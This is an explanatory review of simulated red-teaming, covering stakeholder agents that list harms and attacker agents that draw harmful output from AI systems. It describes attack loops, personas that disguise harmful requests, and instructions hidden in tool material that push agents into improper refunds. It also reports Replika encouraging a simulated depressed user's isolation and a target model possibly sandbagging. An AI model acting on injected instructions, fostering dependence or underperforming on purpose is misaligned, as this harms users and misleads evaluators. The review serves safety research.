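# Simulated red-teaming: using language-model agents to find the harms of AI systems, and checking what they find

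## What is simulated red-teaming?

Red-teaming means probing an AI system, or reasoning about its use, to find harms before they occur. The developer's staff, outside experts, or paid members of the public have usually done this work. In simulated red-teaming, language models do it instead. A researcher tells a model of the kind behind ChatGPT to act as, for example, a worried parent, a lonely user, or someone seeking instructions for a crime, and has it test another AI system. A language model given such a role and task is called an agent.

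### From war games to chatbots

The name comes from military exercises. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colours to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red for the enemy. By the 1960s, the US military was using "red team" for the side that played the Soviet Union in Cold War simulations. That side tried to expose weaknesses in a plan by thinking as the opponent would. Computer security later adopted the practice. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators imitate attackers on its classified systems, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" to do much the same.

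In *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2024) use an analogy from software to distinguish red-teaming from ordinary evaluation. Running a benchmark, a fixed set of test items, is like rerunning a program's existing tests, while red-teaming is like finding new bugs and writing tests for them.

Two projects from 2022 show how red-teaming came to be used on language models. One, at the AI company Anthropic, used human attackers. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 US crowdworkers and told them to "make the AI behave badly" in open-ended conversations, most of them one to four turns long. After each turn, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The researchers let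 each worker decide what counted as harmful. They published all 38,961 attacks. About 80% came from some 50 people, so even this very large collection mostly reflected the ideas of a small group.

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind used a language model to write attacks on a chatbot. The researchers gave the model the opening of a list of questions to ask someone and had it continue the list until they had half a million distinct questions. The chatbot answered each one. A smaller model, trained on an existing set of adversarial conversations, then marked each answer as offensive or not. It flagged 18,444 answers, or 3.7%.

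The researchers also trained the question-writer by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each question that drew an offensive answer. In the most aggressive version, more than 40% of questions drew one, but 78% of all the questions contained the word "invisible" (for example, what would you do if you were invisible?). Raising the hit rate can therefore narrow the search.

Perez and colleagues offered their method as a complement to manual testing, and one of their comparisons supports that view. Of the questions that paid human adversaries had written for an earlier project, 36% were themselves offensive, compared with about 2% to 19% of the model-written questions, depending on the method. People provoked the chatbot more openly, while the models often got offensive answers to innocent-looking questions.

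### Harms on a list and harms in a conversation

Simulated red-teaming covers two different exercises. The first uses stakeholder agents, which are language models told to speak as someone who builds, uses, regulates or is affected by an AI system, and to name the system's harms. These agents work only from a description of the system. After the organisers remove duplicates, the remaining harms form a harm list. The second exercise uses attacker agents, which are language models told to write inputs that make another model behave harmfully. These agents need access to a running system, and the exercise produces a collection of that system's harmful responses.

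In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) described a companion chatbot, an app that acts as a friend or romantic partner, to agents in roles from product manager to clinical pharmacist and asked each for risks. The product manager agent named "incompatibility with existing infrastructure". The parent agent named "developing an unhealthy over-reliance on the chatbot", to the detriment of real-life social development. The agents in purely technical roles missed this harm, although earlier literature had documented it, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge.

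*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) tested a real product, the widely used companion app Replika. A language model played nine characters, including people with depression, post-traumatic stress disorder and eating disorders, and held conversations with the app. In a scenario about social withdrawal, Replika told the character with depression, "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you."

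Both results raise the same worry, but they are different kinds of evidence. The parent agent's sentence is a hypothesis about what might happen to a child over months, and the agent could write it without any chatbot doing anything. The Replika reply is an observed event, but each scenario stopped after 15 turns and the user was simulated, so nobody became dependent. Showing that the reply leads to the harm would take evidence about real users, which neither exercise collects.

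Stakeholder agents can also look for risks in systems that nobody has built, whereas attacker agents need a system to attack. *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026) applied stakeholder agents to four uses of AI, from most to least mature: a companion chatbot, an AI toy, a "griefbot" for the bereaved, and an end-of-life "death app" that was only a concept. The agents followed the Futures Wheel, a brainstorming method that repeatedly asks "if this occurs, what happens next?", and produced 27 to 47 distinct risks for each use.

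Four terms recur in work with attacker agents, and the Replika study illustrates them all.

The **target** is the model or system under test, here Replika.

A **persona** is the description of a person that an agent adopts: role, background, attitude and motive. In Juneja and Lomidze's study, each persona was a card describing personal history, personality traits and manner of speaking, and a clinical psychologist chose the most suitable card for each character. A persona does not have to be hostile. Their character with depression talked to Replika without trying to trick it, in scenarios the researchers chose because an ordinary conversation with such a person could go wrong. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds, giving the attacking model the persona of a political strategist in some runs and a yoga instructor in others.

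The **judge** is the person or model that decides whether a response counts as harmful. Juneja and Lomidze used OpenAI's GPT-5, which agreed with them on 86.8% of the 250 exchanges they had labelled by hand. GPT-5 judged 15.2% of Replika's replies harmful. If the share was similar in the hand-labelled sample, a judge that called every reply harmless would have agreed with the labels about 85% of the time, almost as often as GPT-5 did.

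The **attack success rate** is the number of attempts whose responses the judge labels harmful, divided by the number of attempts. Replika's rate was 15.2%, counting each reply as an attempt (about 254 of 1,674). The rate depends heavily on what the researchers chose to try. In a scenario where a character with an eating disorder wanted to make up for having eaten, 62.5% of replies were harmful, compared with none in the four scenarios specific to anxiety. A different mix of scenarios would have produced a different overall rate from the same app, so the rate doesn't measure how often real users get harmful replies.

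### Why simulate at all?

Cost is usually the first reason given for using language models instead of people to red-team. Perez and colleagues argued that human annotation is expensive, which limits how many failures people can find and how varied they are. Anthropic mostly paid people between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations, so at those rates its whole collection would have cost roughly $60,000 to $75,000. That makes untrained people affordable in large numbers, but clinicians, lawyers and weapons experts are still too expensive to hire in bulk.

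Simulated red-teaming isn't always larger in scale than red-teaming by people. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran 32,555 conversations between simulated teenagers and 18 chatbots, fewer than the attacks Anthropic's crowdworkers produced four years earlier, though a single conversation could last 20 exchanges. Simulation did give the researchers more control. They could stop a conversation when a chatbot refused something, copy it, and have the teenager accept the refusal in one copy and push back in another. When the teenager pushed back, chatbots failed to keep within limits on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse more often, by 10 to 12 percentage points.

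They also ran every scenario with and without a standing instruction that gave the user's age and directed the chatbot to put safety first. This comparison would be difficult with human testers, who can't have the same conversation twice. With the instruction, failures involving emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, but failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%. People still did a lot of the work, with twelve clinicians helping to write the scenarios and scoring criteria.

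Simulation also spares people from potentially harmful conversations. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) compares red-teamers with content moderators, whose repeated exposure to disturbing material has well-documented effects on mental health. It adds that red-teamers also help create the material, because they have to role-play with the model. However, *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) finds little empirical research on the psychological effects of the work, and Ganguli and colleagues reported that their crowdworkers enjoyed the task and felt no significant negative emotions. Those workers could choose their own topics, unlike someone assigned to test for child abuse material. The case for sparing users is much stronger, because nobody could responsibly send depressed teenagers to a chatbot to see whether it encourages them to hurt themselves.

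The remaining reason is that, as Zhou and colleagues observe, organisations often cannot assemble representative groups of users, regulators and marginalised people to assess a system. Fröhling and colleagues add that those who do attend are poor at this task, because people undervalue distant outcomes and play down rare but extreme events. Agents cost little to convene and can take any role, but they may not represent it accurately. Deng and colleagues say that automated personas "only approximate real human perspectives", and some harms may be visible only to people who have lived through them. Researchers will also find it hardest to check a simulation against the views of the groups that are hardest to recruit. Zhou and colleagues want simulation to give human participants a starting point, not to replace them.

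### The complaint about red-teaming

Red-teaming was already under criticism before simulation was introduced. The 2023 US executive order on AI defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", which leaves open what counts as a flaw, who should look for it, and what happens after it is found. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six publicly reported exercises and the research literature, and found no agreement on scope, structure or criteria for success. The organisers of only three of the six exercises had published examples of the harmful behaviour. Crowdworkers short of time tended to return to whichever topics produced bad output most easily, so harder areas may have gone untested. Feffer and colleagues thought red-teaming potentially valuable, but wrote that treating it as a cure for every risk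 comes close to "security theater".

Two years later, red-teaming practice still varied widely. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 190 of them automated. They found that the instructions varied along thirteen dimensions, so two tests of the same system for the same class of harm might have almost nothing in common. They also found that this variation affects the results.

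A related criticism is that red-teamers focus on harms that are easy to measure. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who make or reuse collections of adversarial prompts. Twenty saw red-teaming as a search for attacks that work, and 19 concentrated on single prompts with single replies. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues argue that the field covers "narrow slices of AI risk": harms that are simple to measure, that regulators ask about, or that have caused public controversy. Fifteen of the interviewees were doctoral students and only three came from industry, so the interviews are better evidence about academic datasets than about what companies do in private.

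*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that AI evaluation in general captures first-order effects, such as whether an output is toxic, but misses second-order effects, such as changes in how people behave after long use. Over-reliance on a companion chatbot is a second-order effect.

Simulation does not obviously solve these problems. Attacker agents make attack success rates easier to produce, which if anything strengthens the tendency to focus on what is easy to count. Stakeholder agents do look for second-order harms, but a fluent model can list many of these for any product, so a long list is not evidence that the harms are real.

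The value of simulated red-teaming therefore depends on whether it finds the harms that people would find, and whether it also finds harms that they would miss. Researchers can test the first fairly directly by giving people and agents the same system and comparing the results. The second is more interesting but harder to establish, because a harm that appears only in the simulation's results may be real or a plausible invention, and researchers cannot tell which by comparing those results with what people found.

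## How do agents playing stakeholders produce a list of harms?

A harm list depends heavily on which viewpoints the organisers choose, how they ask a language model to write from each one, and how they merge the answers.

### One model and a grid of stakeholders

Researchers were using language models this way before they spoke of agents. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool for "anticipating harms of AI" built on GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. The researchers tried it on five uses of AI: hiring, loan applications, content moderation, disease diagnosis, and monitoring employees' messages for toxic language. For hiring, they wrote a list of stakeholders by hand, including the applicant, the hiring manager, the applicant's family, and people who might apply later. They then had GPT-3 write lists for the other four uses, with the hiring list as an example,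 and refined the results.

Buçinca and colleagues then built a grid called an ethical matrix, which ethicists had first used to think through biotechnology in food. Each row is a stakeholder and each column is a way for the system to go wrong. The columns combine four distinctions: whether the error was a false positive or a false negative, whether it happened once or repeatedly, whether it was egregious or of unstated severity, and whether the text named a kind of harm or left it open. This gives 16 columns. Each cell held an unfinished story in the second person. In one, the reader is a job applicant whom the system has wrongly judged unqualified, and who "may be harmed because…". GPT-3 completed every story three times, and so did crowdworkers.

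This produced 4,113 completions, and the researchers rejected only 7% as nonsense or not harmful. Switching between false positives and false negatives changed the mix of harms in most of the five uses. Describing the error as repeated or egregious made no detectable difference in any of them, perhaps because the wording barely changed (in one case, from "a post" to "posts"). A grid can therefore look more thorough than it is, since these 16 columns produced roughly the variety in kinds of harm that four would have.

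GPT-3 and the crowdworkers each found a similar number of kinds of harm, and their pooled answers covered more kinds than either set alone. For loan applications, GPT-3 averaged 10.3 kinds per stakeholder, the crowdworkers 9.0, and the two together 13.7. But the pool also contained twice as many completions, so some of the gain may come from having more answers.

Nine professionals in responsible AI then reviewed the lists, and all of them found sensible harms that they thought they would have missed. One had forgotten about the strain on content moderators. Some worried that instead of thinking up harms, they would have to sort through hundreds of them. Buçinca and colleagues recommend the tool mainly as a second check, after a team has thought of harms itself. They also acknowledge a large gap. Every story starts with a malfunction, so the tool isn't designed to find the harms of a system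 that works as intended, such as over-reliance on a companion chatbot.

*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) brought the exercise into the software where people write prompts for new AI applications. In a preliminary study, none of the six participants without expertise in responsible AI said they usually thought about harms at that stage. Farsight compares the user's prompt with more than 3,000 news reports of AI failures and displays a warning if enough of them resemble it, so even a very dangerous application would not trigger a warning if it had no precedent.

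The user can then open a tree of possible harms. A language model (Google's PaLM 2 in the published examples) proposes uses for the application, then stakeholders for each use, then harms for each stakeholder. The user can edit, delete or add items at every level. For a prompt that gives feedback on essays, one branch starts with teachers using it on their students' writing and ends with students feeling they aren't getting personal feedback. In a study with 42 people at a large technology company, participants were better at identifying harms on their own after using Farsight.

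Both tools name stakeholders, but a single model writes for all of them. A "hiring manager" has no history or attitude beyond the label, and cannot react to what an "applicant" has written. Both tools also stop at the harm to each stakeholder. Farsight's tree has no further level for what happens when thousands of people suffer that harm, although its users reported thinking beyond immediate harms. Fröhling and colleagues make the same complaint about earlier tools in general. Still, these tools are close to stakeholder agents, because telling GPT-3 to imagine that it is a hiring manager is already most of what it takes to make one.

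Asking one model is still common. The tool in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) has GPT-4.1 play a brainstorming participant with expertise in AI. The model produces one risk at a time, in under ten words, and files it under one of six fixed headings. *ECHO* (2025) keeps the grid of stories but crosses stakeholders with types of AI bias. It has people and ChatGPT-4 choose harms from multiple-choice options, which makes their answers easy to compare but rules out any harm not listed.

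### A kit for building groups of agents

Ashkinaze, Fry and colleagues (2024) introduced *Plurals*, a free programming library for setting up groups of language-model agents. They were concerned that a single model tends to reduce many viewpoints to one. Inspired by citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public meet to discuss a policy, they divided the process into three components.

An **agent** gets a profile and a task. If it will see other agents' answers, it also gets instructions for using them, such as to criticise and revise.

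A **structure** determines whose output each agent sees. In an ensemble, the agents work in parallel without seeing each other's answers. In a chain, each agent builds on the answers before it, and in a debate, two agents take turns. In a graph, the designer draws arrows between agents, and each agent sees the answers of those whose arrows point to it. Designers can use the arrows to give an agent more influence. In one example, the agents review a company email about a workplace incident. An agent playing a woman comments first, and the agents playing a human resources manager, a public relations representative and a new employee read her comments before writing their own.

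A **moderator** is an agent that summarises the discussion at the end without taking part in it. The designer can tell it what to keep, for instance only the most novel ideas, so the summary can depend as much on the moderator's instructions as on the agents' answers.

The designer can type in a phrase as an agent's profile, such as "a graphic designer", or the software can build the profile from the American National Election Studies, a survey of US voters. To do this, the software finds a real respondent who meets the designer's criteria, such as a Californian under 40, and turns that person's demographic details and political views into a persona. It samples respondents by survey weight, so a large random group of agents resembles the US population.

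Ashkinaze and colleagues tested whether simulated focus groups produce ideas that appeal to the people they simulate. Conservatives preferred a simulated group's ideas for a solar panel company to those of a single model in 88% of trials. Liberals preferred the simulated groups' proposals on charter schools in 69% of trials and on homeless shelters in 66%. These experiments measured only appeal, so they don't show whether simulated groups can identify what would harm the people they simulate.

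### Six attitudes and three rounds

Fröhling and colleagues used Plurals to run the Futures Wheel on their four AI uses. These were the companion chatbot, a soft toy that answers science questions from children aged 5 to 12, a griefbot that imitates a dead relative using old messages and other records, and a "death app" that would match people who want to end their lives with providers of assisted dying.

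The researchers chose these uses from 13 candidates, and one condition was that a use could plausibly produce systemic risks. They dropped AI-powered exoskeletons for workers, for example, because these seemed unlikely to produce a broad enough set of risks. The study therefore doesn't show what the pipeline would produce for a fairly harmless product, or whether its list would be shorter.

Each run has six agents. Fröhling and colleagues told each one that it was taking part in a Futures Wheel and gave it an attitude towards recent developments in AI: alarmed, sceptical, overwhelmed, curious, cautiously optimistic or enthusiastic. The attitude is the whole persona. The agent has no job, age or connection with the product, so it is a stakeholder only in a loose sense.

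In the first round, the agent lists the direct, or first-order, consequences of the AI use. In the second, it considers the use along with each first-order consequence and lists the second-order consequences that follow. In the third, it considers the use and the consequences from both earlier rounds, following each path, and lists systemic consequences, each with one significant impact. In one example run for the companion chatbot, the six agents together produced 19 first-order, 60 second-order and 100 systemic consequences.

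One risk on the chatbot's list is that "traditional social support networks weaken globally" (the systemic consequence), leading to "higher vulnerability to health crises" and greater reliance on technology (the impact). The published lists give only these last two links of each chain. The first two might be that lonely people take their troubles to the chatbot (first order) and so call their friends less often (second order), though this beginning is invented here for illustration. The agent would then have to get from fewer calls between friends to weaker support networks around the world.

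The jump in scale comes from the instructions. Fröhling and colleagues adapted their definition of a systemic consequence from the code of practice for the EU's AI Act. Such a consequence must have a significant impact on international markets, or affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, in a way that can spread at scale. They told the agents to list several of these consequences for every path, and to state each as a present certainty rather than a possibility. The agents could not answer that a path had no such consequence. This explains much of the tone of the lists, in which trust in mental health systems "collapses nationally" and cybersecurity threats disrupt international commerce. With these instructions, an agent would probably list systemic-sounding risks for almost any product.

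The experts who later rated the risks also saw only the last two links, along with the AI use and the definition of systemic risk. They could judge whether a companion chatbot might weaken support networks, but not whether the agent had a good argument for it.

Fröhling and colleagues added the attitudes because, in a pilot without them, more than 90% of the third-round outputs were risks, and they wanted a more even mix of risks and benefits. That is a slightly odd goal for a tool for finding risks, since the pipeline later discards the benefits. A better reason to add attitudes is that they might lead agents to different risks. An enthusiastic agent that imagines the toy in every home might think of harms that come with success, such as one company controlling what children learn, while an alarmed agent concentrates on failure. It is unclear whether this happens. Fröhling and colleagues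 report that the attitudes made the consequences more diverse, but the difference they describe is that pessimistic agents produced mostly risks and optimistic agents produced more benefits. That doesn't show that optimistic agents found any risks that the pessimistic ones missed.

### From consequences to a list

After the three rounds, each agent stays in character and labels the consequences it proposed as risks, benefits or unclear. The finding that optimists produce more benefits may therefore partly reflect how they label their ideas.

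Some of the labels are open to dispute. One specialist who reviewed the risks set aside an expansion of international health services because they could not see how it was bad.

A model then removes duplicates. It looks for repeats within the first agent's risks and compares each of the other five lists in turn with the growing collection. In the chatbot example, it merged "traditional social support networks weaken globally" with another agent output that said the same thing without "traditional" and "globally". Fröhling and colleagues ran the whole pipeline 30 times for each AI use. The toy produced the fewest items on average and the griefbot the most:

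| AI use | Consequences | Labelled as risks | After removing duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI toy | 86 | 32 | 27 |
| Griefbot | 110 | 58 | 47 |

Most of the reduction comes from discarding benefits and unclear items. For the toy, labelling removes 54 items and merging removes only five, partly because the researchers told the model to merge only items with "exactly the same meaning". With the published prompts, the model also checks for repeats within the first agent's list but not within any of the other five, so if a later agent repeated itself, both versions could stay in the list.

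Fröhling and colleagues published lists of risks that they call representative, with 21 for the chatbot, 27 for the toy, 31 for the griefbot and 24 for the death app. Risks within a list still overlap. The chatbot's list includes a deterioration in the population's physical and mental health, a widespread decline in mental health, and a global rise in mental health emergencies, all of which burden healthcare. Many readers would count these three as one risk, so the number of "unique" risks is closer to a count of differently worded statements than of separate problems.

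Fröhling and colleagues had another OpenAI model, o3, assign each finished risk to one category: political, economic, social, technological, environmental or legal. One of the researchers independently categorised 25 risks from a chatbot run, and the model's answers had a weighted F1 score of 0.86 when compared with the researcher's. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a classifier misses items that belong in a category or puts the wrong items there. The weighted version averages the scores across categories, counting common categories more. A score of 0.86 is good, but it rests on one person's judgement and one AI use, and it measures agreement about the risks' topics, not whether they are risks at all.

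Fröhling and colleagues used the ensemble structure and ran each step in a separate session, so each of the six agents sees only its own earlier answers. They chose six partly because guides to foresight exercises recommend groups of about that size, but people in a workshop can hear one another. The six agents are the same model answering six times, with a word or two of the prompt changed and some randomness in its choice of words. This is more like interviewing one person six times than convening a panel. Zhou and colleagues later built a system in which agents do see their neighbours' ideas.

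The model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model now long out of date. GPT-5 was already available, and in a trial of ten runs per model it produced about 122 consequences per run, compared with 81 for GPT-4.1 mini. Fröhling and colleagues chose the smaller model because it was about four times faster and cost roughly 75 times less per run. A stronger model would probably produce a longer list today, but not necessarily a more varied one. In the trial, social consequences dominated and environmental ones were almost absent with both OpenAI models and Meta's Llama 3.3.

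### Giving the agents something to go on

Zhou and colleagues gave their agents roles instead of attitudes, and partly automated the choice of roles. They started with the kinds of people that AI governance guidance recommends including, such as domain experts, regulators and people affected by a system's decisions. They drew up a longer list from the risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency, that included roles such as data collector and technical auditor. Then they had a language model recommend further stakeholders, and use those to recommend more.

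To avoid near-duplicates, they converted each description into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is closer to 1 when the descriptions are more alike. If a new stakeholder's cosine with an existing one reached a set threshold, they merged the two. The process ended when a round added nobody new or when it reached a fixed limit. This process can find people the designers forgot, but only if the model associates them with the product.

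Giving an agent a role adds no information about real people in that position. An agent playing a parent can draw only on what the model learned about parents in training. The survey-based personas in Plurals partly solve this, but the survey concerns US politics, and Fröhling and colleagues could have used it but chose attitudes instead. An obvious next step would be to interview several dozen users of companion chatbots and build an agent from each transcript. No harm-finding system from 2026 appears to have done this, although several projects use human data for related tasks.

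*PersonaCite* (2026) grounds its personas in customer feedback and lets designers interview them, but for user research rather than for finding harms. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) uses a model aligned with people's ratings to score far more scenarios than people could read. The ratings are of the kind collected in earlier work, where members of the public read scenarios set before and after a policy and rated them from 1 to 5 for severity, number of people affected and plausibility. Such a model could help rank a list of harms, but it wouldn't find new ones.

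Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, provide some evidence that role-play alone is a weak basis for deciding who is affected. They assembled 1,260 AI policies and 711 expert analyses, and tested whether models could predict which of 12 broad groups a policy would affect and whether it would benefit or harm them. A small model they trained on such cases scored an F1 of 0.62 for identifying the groups and 0.85 for predicting benefit or harm. Much larger models given only a prompt scored at most 0.44 and 0.68.

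AHA!, Farsight and the method Zhou and colleagues use to recommend stakeholders all depend on identifying who is affected, and all leave that step largely to a prompted model. The comparison with Le and colleagues' work is imperfect, because policies differ from products and the expert analyses may also have overlooked people. But Le and colleagues could at least count their models' mistakes, because they had a record to compare the predictions with, and no such record exists yet for a griefbot or a death app.

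## How do agents playing attackers draw out harmful behaviour?

Unlike stakeholder agents, attacker agents get replies from the target system, so they can learn from each attempt. Most of them work in a loop. The attacker takes a request that the target should refuse and writes a new version of it. The target replies, and a judge scores the reply. The attacker then uses the score, and sometimes an explanation of what went wrong, to write the next version. Some attackers stop at the first success, while others run for a set number of rounds and collect as many successes as they can.

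An attacker that only tries to raise its score will keep returning to whatever worked last time, as DeepMind's question-writer did with invisibility. RainbowPlus, an automated method from 2025, guards against this by searching a grid of harm categories, such as incitement to discrimination, and attack styles, such as deliberate misspelling. A language model rewrites the starting requests to fit different combinations of the two, and the program keeps successful prompts from across the grid to build on in later rounds.

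### Adding a person to the attack

Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Persona Teaming* that such methods specify the harm and the disguise but not who is asking. They added personas to RainbowPlus to create PersonaTeaming, which they tested on a single target. In 2026 Deng and colleagues extended the test to six targets.

They wrote four personas by hand. Two are "red-teaming experts": a Washington political strategist who is skilled at psychological manipulation and motivated by ideology, and a Moscow historian who uses selective evidence to revise the historical record. The other two are "regular AI users": a stay-at-home mother in Austin who sometimes feels isolated late at night, and a yoga instructor in Pittsburgh who favours natural remedies. The details aren't always coherent, since the strategist is 35 but has more than two decades of professional experience.

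OpenAI's GPT-4o then rewrote each starting request in character. For both types of persona, it had the same instructions to produce a new harmful prompt that fits how the person would think and communicate. The yoga instructor, like the strategist, is therefore trying to get a harmful answer, and is an ordinary user only in background and manner. Deng and colleagues said in 2025 that they did not design the method to imitate what people with these backgrounds would really do.

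Researchers can also have the program invent personas as it goes. For each starting request, GPT-4o writes a new persona of the chosen type. It then rates the new persona and the current one from 0 to 1 for how well they suit the request, considering background, behaviour, relevant skills and whether the persona offers a fresh angle. The program keeps the persona with the higher rating, or the new one if they tie, which helps to stop the search from settling on a single character. In the 2025 test, this produced 200 different experts.

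The rating is only a prediction that GPT-4o makes before the persona has written anything, and the results of the attacks never change it. A persona could fail repeatedly and still be kept because GPT-4o predicted that it would work.

### What the personas changed

Deng and colleagues compared nine conditions: RainbowPlus alone, RainbowPlus with each of the four fixed personas, RainbowPlus with generated experts or users, and each kind of generated persona without RainbowPlus. They took up to 150 starting requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests for testing models. They attacked two models each from OpenAI, Google and the Qwen family, all now well behind the best available.

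Besides the attack success rate, they reported the share of rounds with at least one success, and a diversity score. The diversity score is 1 minus Self-BLEU, a measure of how many words the prompts have in common, so it rises when the prompts repeat fewer of each other's words. These are the averages over the six targets:

| Condition | Attack success rate | Rounds with a success | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
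| RainbowPlus alone | 0.153 | 0.582 | 0.592 |
| With political strategist | 0.210 | 0.677 | 0.553 |
| With historical revisionist | 0.257 | 0.780 | 0.580 |
| With stay-at-home mother | 0.143 | 0.545 | 0.565 |
| With yoga instructor | 0.133 | 0.553 | 0.633 |
| With generated experts | 0.223 | 0.622 | 0.632 |
| With generated users | 0.160 | 0.608 | 0.670 |
| Generated experts only | 0.190 | 0.570 | 0.510 |
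| Generated users only | 0.142 | 0.568 | 0.535 |

The reported diversity averages for the fixed personas are higher than the model-by-model results give. The revisionist's six scores, for example, average 0.54, not the reported 0.58. Correcting the averages would not change the overall pattern.

The historical revisionist had the highest success rate, 68% above the baseline, but its prompts were slightly less varied. Part of its success may come from its tendency to set requests in the past, which was already one of RainbowPlus's attack styles. Generated experts were the only condition with both a large gain in success and a gain in diversity. Their success rate was 46% above the baseline, but the share of rounds with at least one success rose only from 58% to 62%. This suggests that they mostly produced more successes in rounds that would have had some anyway.

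In the 2026 paper, both fixed user personas did worse than RainbowPlus alone. In the 2025 test, where GPT-4o was the only target, both had beaten it, scoring 0.13 to its 0.11. The 2026 paper reuses those GPT-4o figures, so the five targets it added reversed the result. A small gain on one model is therefore weak evidence that a persona helps in general.

The conditions without RainbowPlus show why success rates need to be considered alongside a measure of variety. Against the larger Qwen model, generated users alone succeeded in 21% of attempts, twice the baseline rate. But their diversity score was 0.10, because the prompts had become nearly identical to one another and stayed close to the starting requests.

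Deng and colleagues think that different parts of a persona affect different outcomes. Motives and goals seem to raise success, while everyday details such as age, job, location and family seem to raise diversity by supplying new vocabulary and settings. The results fit this only loosely, since the stay-at-home mother has as much everyday detail as anyone but still scored below the baseline for diversity. The experts' descriptions also list manipulative skills, so they differ from the users in more than motive. A better test would be to give the yoga instructor a motive and change nothing else about her, but none of the nine conditions does this.

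### The harms were already on the list

HarmBench and the RainbowPlus grid determine which harms the attackers pursue, and a persona mainly changes how they ask. For example, the strategist turned a request for a sexist argument into a question about material for a political campaign, which is a different way to elicit a harm that someone had already identified.

The user personas show this limit clearly. The yoga instructor distrusts mainstream medicine and uses AI for health research, so an obvious risk is that a chatbot will encourage her to give up a treatment she needs. The mother's isolation at night suggests a risk of emotional dependence, which Juneja and Lomidze looked for when they had a simulated user with depression talk to Replika. PersonaTeaming has each woman rephrase someone else's harmful request, without considering what could go wrong for her.

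Deng and colleagues also suggest using personas to check whether a model's safety behaviour stays the same when a request comes from a rural retiree or someone who isn't a native English speaker. They recommend reporting the personas that failed to draw out harm as well as those that succeeded. This check would be useful, but it needs a different experiment. PersonaTeaming rewrites the request for each persona, so a difference in success may come from what the request asked for rather than who seemed to be asking.

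GPT-4o also had too many roles. It wrote the attacks, rated the personas, judged the replies and, in one of the six tests, was the target. If GPT-4o fails to recognise some kind of harm, it will score every attack that draws out that harm as a failure. In 2025 Deng and colleagues warned that such judges may do badly on subjective matters like bias against marginalised groups, which is where a wider range of personas ought to help most.

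### Who should explain a failed attack?

Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, divided the step between one attempt and the next into two jobs. A critic C reads the record τₖ of attempt k and explains why it failed, cₖ = C(τₖ). A proposer P then uses the last attack xₖ and the criticism cₖ to write the next attack, xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ, cₖ). Either job can be done by a separate session of the model or by the target itself, in the same session that has just resisted the attack.

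The targets were agents that use tools, working in simulated telecom, customer-management, workflow and coding systems. Some attacks were direct instructions from a malicious user, and others were instructions hidden in material the agent came across during a legitimate task. The judge inspected the simulated system afterwards and counted an attack only if the agent had carried out the malicious task, such as issuing an improper refund. This is a firmer standard than a model's opinion of whether a reply sounds unsafe.

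When separate sessions criticised each attempt and wrote the next one, 57.3% of attacks succeeded. The success rate rose to 63.2% when the target did the criticism and a separate attacker wrote the next attempt, but fell to 46.2% when the target did both.

The target makes a good critic because it still has the instructions, tool results and reasoning that led to its decision, while an outside critic has only what the researchers give it. Kang and colleagues tested this by removing the reasoning from the record the target could review, and the success rate of direct attacks on Anthropic's Opus 4.7 fell from 42% to 25%.

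The target makes a poor proposer partly because it refuses. Refusals rose from 13.9% of tasks to 47.8% when it had to write the next attack against itself. But in one set-up GPT-5.1 refused only 3.6% of tasks, and the success rate of direct attacks still fell from 85.5% to 60.6%, so its proposals must have been weaker. Kang and colleagues say this is consistent with sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), but they don't claim to know why the proposals were weaker.

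In a smaller test on GPT-5.5, splitting the jobs this way again worked best. But giving the target both jobs was no longer the worst choice overall, since it beat separate sessions in three of the four settings. The size of the gain from the target's own criticism is uncertain. The largest gain was in direct workflow attacks, where success rose from 44.4% to 66.7%, but readers cannot check it because the published breakdown for those attacks appears to repeat the telecom figures.

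A low attack success rate may mean that the target is safe, or that the attacker's own safety training weakened its attacks. Any attacker agent built from a model with safety training could have this problem, including the one in PersonaTeaming.

### A society of agents

*Kaleidoscopic Teaming in Multi Agent Simulations* (2025) describes a more complex setting, in which the model under test plays all the agents in a run and the agents interact with one another. The researchers created a society of 100 agents of eight types, including finance, health, food and music agents, and gave them 32 tools between them.

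In each round, the program picks one or more agents at random. A separate model, the "kaleidoscope", writes a challenging scenario that these agents could handle with their tools. The scenario runs for up to ten interactions. An orchestrator decides whose turn it is and assigns each agent beliefs and emotions as the story develops. Several judges then score each agent from −2 (catastrophic harm) to 2 (a significant benefit to others), and the lowest score counts. Another model summarises each agent's weaknesses, and the kaleidoscope uses the summary to write later scenarios. The attacker here doesn't have to pose as anyone, because it creates the situation that the agents respond to.

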